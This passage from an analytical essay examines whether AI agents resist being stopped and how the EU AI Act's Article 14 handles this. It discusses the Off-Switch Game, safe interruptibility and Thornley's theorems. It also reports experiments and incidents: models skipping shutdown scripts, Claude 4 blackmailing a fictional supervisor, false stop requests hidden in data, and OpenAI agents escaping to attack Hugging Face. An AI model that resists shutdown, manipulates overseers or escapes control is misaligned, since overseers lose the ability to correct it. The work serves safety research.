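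Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

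Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The robot's choices then have these average values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- **Waiting for a human who always judges correctly:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- **Waiting for a human who errs 30% of the time:** 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7

A perfect human blocks only the harmful action, so waiting gains 2 points. The fallible human blocks 30% of the good actions and lets through 30% of the bad ones, which makes waiting worse than acting. If the human errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which exceeds the 7 points from acting only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on how far it trusts the human's judgement.

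Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit the human would allow (0.9 × 10 = 9) and the expected harm the human would prevent (0.1 × 20 = 2). Here the advantage is 2, because waiting is worth 9 and the next best option is worth 7.

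The result depends on how uncertain the robot is. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If the chance of harm rises from 10% to 20%, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting for the human who errs 30% of the time is worth 4.4, so the robot waits.

The human's decision also has to carry information. If the switch shut the robot down at random 10% of the time, like a power cut, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The same reasoning applies if a human presses the button for no reason.

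Real people tend to make more mistakes when little is at stake. For this case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to wait is then:

Δ = *σ*² × *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly, *E* is the average over the robot's beliefs, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when the first term, what it gains from the human's knowledge, is larger than the second, what it would lose if the human overruled it at random.

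The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot could find out in some other way, it might do better to keep running, learn the answer and decide for itself. If the robot is made less certain than the evidence justifies, it has a stronger incentive to wait but becomes less useful, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

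Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine should defer to humans only under some conditions. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks their model, also finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is very certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

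Article 14 settles the toddler problem differently, by giving the stop button to an overseer whom the deployer must choose for competence. The overseer does not have to be right 82% of the time to keep the power to use it. The agent must stop even if the recruiter presses the button because he has misread a chart. A system that deferred only when deference looked worthwhile would fall short of the Act whenever it judged the recruiter to be wrong.

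### What an agent learns from being stopped

The Off-Switch Game models a single decision. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong examined what happens when people repeatedly interrupt an agent that is still learning.

In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out falls to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended this, but the interruptions have become part of the task it is learning.

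Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite these overrides, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no learned reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They update the estimate for an action like this:

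- **Q-learning:** reward + *γ* × value of the best next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to stand still, Sarsa counts that against the step that led there, whereas Q-learning ignores it.

Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the agent can choose between two routes. The first earns 1 per step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 in total, but passes a place where people interrupt the agent at least half the time. These interruptions cut the route's value to at most 1.75. The second earns 0.9 per step, is worth 1.8 in total and avoids that place. Sarsa learns to take the second route, and so avoids the people who would stop it, while Q-learning learns to take the first. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a small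 change to its update rule. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of situations, all reachable from one another, and an agent that tries every action in each of them infinitely often. They also assume that the designer has rewarded the right things. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether other methods can have the property, including "policy search", which developers commonly use to train language models, and how to make an agent prepare for a stop announced in advance without resisting it.

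The proofs let some presses of the button have no effect, which fits badly with Article 14. If every press interrupted the agent, it might never explore enough to learn the task. The share of ignored presses shrinks towards zero over time, but under one permitted schedule it would still be one in ten after 100 visits to the same situation, and one in a hundred after 10,000. No overseer of a high-risk system could accept that. The provider can avoid the problem by letting the agent learn in a simulation and freezing its behaviour before sale, because Orseau and Armstrong's result also covers an agent that has already learned the best behaviour.

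The warehouse problem can return when the provider trains the next version on customers' logs. If every run that a recruiter stopped counts as a failure, the new version may learn to avoid whatever makes recruiters press stop, which could include showing them its mistakes. Deleting the stopped runs does not reliably fix this, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion is also likely to distort what the agent learns. The provider should therefore train versions with and without these runs and compare how they behave when someone is about to stop them.

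### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024. Thorstad sets out his main theorem, which concerns an agent that can make the pressing of a shutdown button more or less likely. It makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
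- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

"Prefer" here describes what the agent reliably chooses and implies no feelings. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

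Suppose the recruitment agent values finishing its task at 100 and being stopped at 20, and the recruiter will press stop with a probability of 30%. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If the agent can lower the probability to 10%, interfering is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. Under the last assumption, interfering has no drawback in itself, so the agent interferes. If finishing were worth only 10, because the agent expected to do the task badly, it would instead try to make the recruiter more likely to press stop.

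Thornley's paper also shows that such agents will often interfere with shutdown even when they have to give something up to do it, and that more patient agents will give up more. For an agent that earns 1 point an hour and values each hour at 90% of the one before, staying on is worth 10 points. At 99%, it is worth 100. This is awkward for developers, who need patient agents for long projects.

Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the agents people will build. His main objection is that a request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the Off-Switch Game. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes will also treat interfering with a button differently from interfering after somebody has asked it to stop, which violates the proof's last assumption. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the street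 but drops it when told to.

His objection is more persuasive for existential catastrophes than for Article 14. He asks whether an agent would ignore an emphatic warning that it is about to cause such a catastrophe. The recruiter gives no such warning when he presses stop, and may only want to check a chart. An agent with strong evidence that its ranking is sound then has little reason to revise its estimate. The argument is weakest for ordinary, mistaken or unexplained stops, which an overseer will make far more often than emergency ones.

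Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that training never covered. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For every such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, so a sufficiently patient agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because modern models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection to the theorem is a good one, but he agrees that including shutdown requests in training could make agents safer.

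Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well whether it runs for two hours or five, but does not favour either length, so it has no reason to avoid a stop in order to run longer. A team led by Carissa Cullen trained agents this way in small grid games where they collect coins. The training rewarded *neutrality*, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each possible run length, and *usefulness*, the share of the available coins it collects in a run of a given length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

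Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for people too. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100. This would matter for the recruitment agent if neutrality made it indifferent to finishing early when nobody had asked it to stop. A provider would have to show that an agent that is neutral about being stopped by the overseer still cares about doing its job.

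### What experiments have found

The theorems describe what agents would do under certain assumptions, and the experimental results come from particular models in particular tests and vary widely with how those tests were worded.

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

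An instruction to comply with the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained how to comply. This suggests that many of the models were following the instruction to finish the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. The experiment covered only one harmless task, but it still matters for Article 14 because overseers often give unclear instructions and a stop should work even then.

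Claude 4 showed a more deliberate kind of resistance in Anthropic's 2025 tests, where it read invented e-mails and then tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor into cancelling its shutdown. Because the researchers constructed the situation, the test shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often it would occur in a real office.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful instructions. They designed each scenario around a motive that might tempt the agent to take a risky action, such as leaking data or deceiving someone. In the scenarios about resisting shutdown, the agents took a risky action in 15.8% of runs. This is not the share of agents that refused to stop, which the study did not measure. The rate was below the 20.9% average for all motives and the 26.0% for taking shortcuts. Chen and colleagues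 suggest this is because safety training has emphasised shutdown. A language model judged the results, and human reviewers agreed with its overall judgement in 87% of a sample of 60.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for Article 14 because it measures whether agents stop when asked. The researchers took records of agents doing software work, inserted a stop request at different points, and recorded the next response. They ran 63,000 such tests across seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

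On average across the models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column comes from runs in which the researchers hid a false stop request in data the agent was reading, so the agent should have kept working.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Obeyed a false request |
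|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a model has no signature to check, much of its apparent resistance to shutdown may be caution about requests from strangers. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine shutdown requests when it could not verify them, but it also ignored nearly all the false ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both kinds, so an outsider could easily halt it.

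Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure to comply. In tests based on real developers' conversations, agents failed to comply 1.4% of the time. In 60.8% of these failures, or slightly under 1% of all the tests in this group, the agent had already confirmed the signature. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish first. When Kimi K3 received a budget warning that included an instruction to stop, it responded with a plan to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

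Some of these failures would not breach Article 14. Biyani and colleagues count every postponement as non-compliance, but the Act can allow a system to complete a step before it halts. An agent that asks for two seconds to finish recording a payment may be doing what the law requires, while one that asks for another hour to finish the job is not. In most of the failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, though, the agents issued their next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an overseer who watched only for a refusal would miss them.

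Good results also need careful interpretation. Four of the models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, each complied in all 3,000 of their tests based on developers' conversations. If those tests were independent, each model's true failure rate would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But the tests came from only 50 conversations, so if a model's behaviour depends mainly on the conversation, the results show only that it would fail in fewer than about 6% of conversations, at the same confidence level.

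Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored 0.95 or more out of 1, while the tests based on real conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of actual use. The two models therefore had difficulty telling the more realistic tests from real use, but the tested models may still have recognised them as tests.

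A limit that matters more for the law is that the study only measures how an agent responds once a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

### Two readings of recital 73

The recitals in the Act's preamble help to interpret it but do not create duties of their own. According to *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and "is responsive to the human operator". There are two ways to read this together with Article 14(4)(e).

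On the narrower reading, an external stop is enough. If revoking the agent's passwords ends its activity regardless of what the model does, the system cannot override the constraint and has responded to the operator. This fits the wording of point (e), which describes what the overseer must be able to do and does not mention the system's tendencies. It also gives the provider a requirement it can prove it has met, since engineers can test a switch thoroughly but no set of tests can show that a language model will never act against its overseer.

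On the wider reading, the provider must also show that the system does not work against the stop. A lawyer could argue that the recital lists responsiveness separately from constraints, so responsiveness must require something more. Article 14(4)(a) offers stronger support because it requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An agent that conceals its errors prevents this, and a recruiter who sees no errors has no reason to press the stop button, even if it works. Article 9 also requires the provider to deal with foreseeable risks, and after the experiments described above, a provider of AI agents would struggle to argue that resistance was unforeseeable.

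Thornley's model suggests a way to decide whether an external stop is enough. His theorem applies only if the agent can change the probability that someone stops it. If nothing the agent does affects that probability, it has no decision to make about the button, and its preferences about shutdown don't matter. The provider should therefore first have to show that the agent can't influence the stop or the information that leads people to use it. An external stop is enough if the provider can show this. If the agent still has some influence, the provider should also have to test how the agent uses that influence.

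This interpretation would be demanding for agents but easy for simpler software to meet, which fits the Act's "appropriate and proportionate" standard. The provider would have to identify the remaining routes of influence, test them under varied conditions and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but would not have to prove that the agent never resists shutdown. No court has yet considered the question.

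When a lawyer asked Thornley online what he thought of Article 14, he replied that it seemed like a good provision and agreed that it could be more specific. The lawyer hoped that later guidance would push companies to fund research on the shutdown problem. But under the reading that an external switch is always enough, a company can comply without doing any such research.

### Which systems and models the rules cover

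Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. The models behind many of them come under separate rules, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 helps providers follow those rules. The code treats loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as a systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is one of four risks that providers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the risk is unacceptable, providers have to reduce it and assess it again.

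The code thus covers the model's behaviour, which Article 14 does not mention, but it does not give a recruiter a stop button. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems". Providers who sign it recognise that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is a stricter starting point than Article 14's requirement that measures be proportionate.

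When a recruitment agent runs on one of the largest models, both sets of rules apply, and the agent's provider can ask the model's provider for its test results. Those results may not apply to the agent. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another, and screening job applications is a different task from either. The agent's provider also adds its own instructions, tools and rewards, any of which could change how the agent responds to a stop.

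Other systems fall under only one set of rules. If a provider builds a hiring agent on a small open model not classed as posing systemic risk, nobody has to assess loss of control under the code. The stop requirement still applies, so the wider reading of recital 73 matters most in this case. A powerful coding agent that is not put to a high-risk use can run on a model whose provider has assessed loss of control, but Article 14 does not give the company using the agent a right to a stop button.

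### When an external stop is enough

For most of today's high-risk systems, the external stop is enough to deal with resistance. Our ranking program reads applications and produces scores. It cannot send messages, change permissions or detect that the recruiter is about to stop it. Typical software that scores exams or assesses loans has the same limits, so a provider would gain little by testing it for resistance to shutdown. The serious problems with stopping such software are those described earlier, such as noticing faults too late.

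This changes when an agent can affect the equipment used to stop it. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers may have permission to alter the service that would revoke its own access. The remedy is the separation recommended in the previous section, which also protects against mistakes by a well-behaved agent.

It is harder to keep an agent from influencing the overseer. Suppose the recruiter would stop a faulty agent 90% of the time if he saw independent statistics, but only 40% of the time if he relied on the agent's own weekly summary. The summary would more than halve the chance of a stop, even though the button works. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for instance if the provider trained the agent to write reports that customers rate highly. The overseer's figures should therefore come from the logs and a separate program, and someone should check a sample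 of the agent's summaries against them.

An external stop also works only if the agent stays where the stop can reach it. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during a test in July 2026 did not. Perez reports that they reached the open internet and that 700 of them took part in an attack on the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models' hacking skills, so the incident is poor evidence about an office assistant. But it shows that a developer can have a stop and not know that it needs to use it. The supermarket has few places to check if its recruitment agent has access to two services, but many more if the agent can open accounts and rent servers.

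Finally, some safe halts require the agent to act, for instance by completing a manoeuvre before someone shuts it down. A time limit and a simple fallback, as in the gas network, reduce this reliance on the agent. If no fallback can bring the system to a safe halt, the agent's compliance with the stop command becomes part of the safety function, and engineers have no established method for verifying that a neural network will comply.
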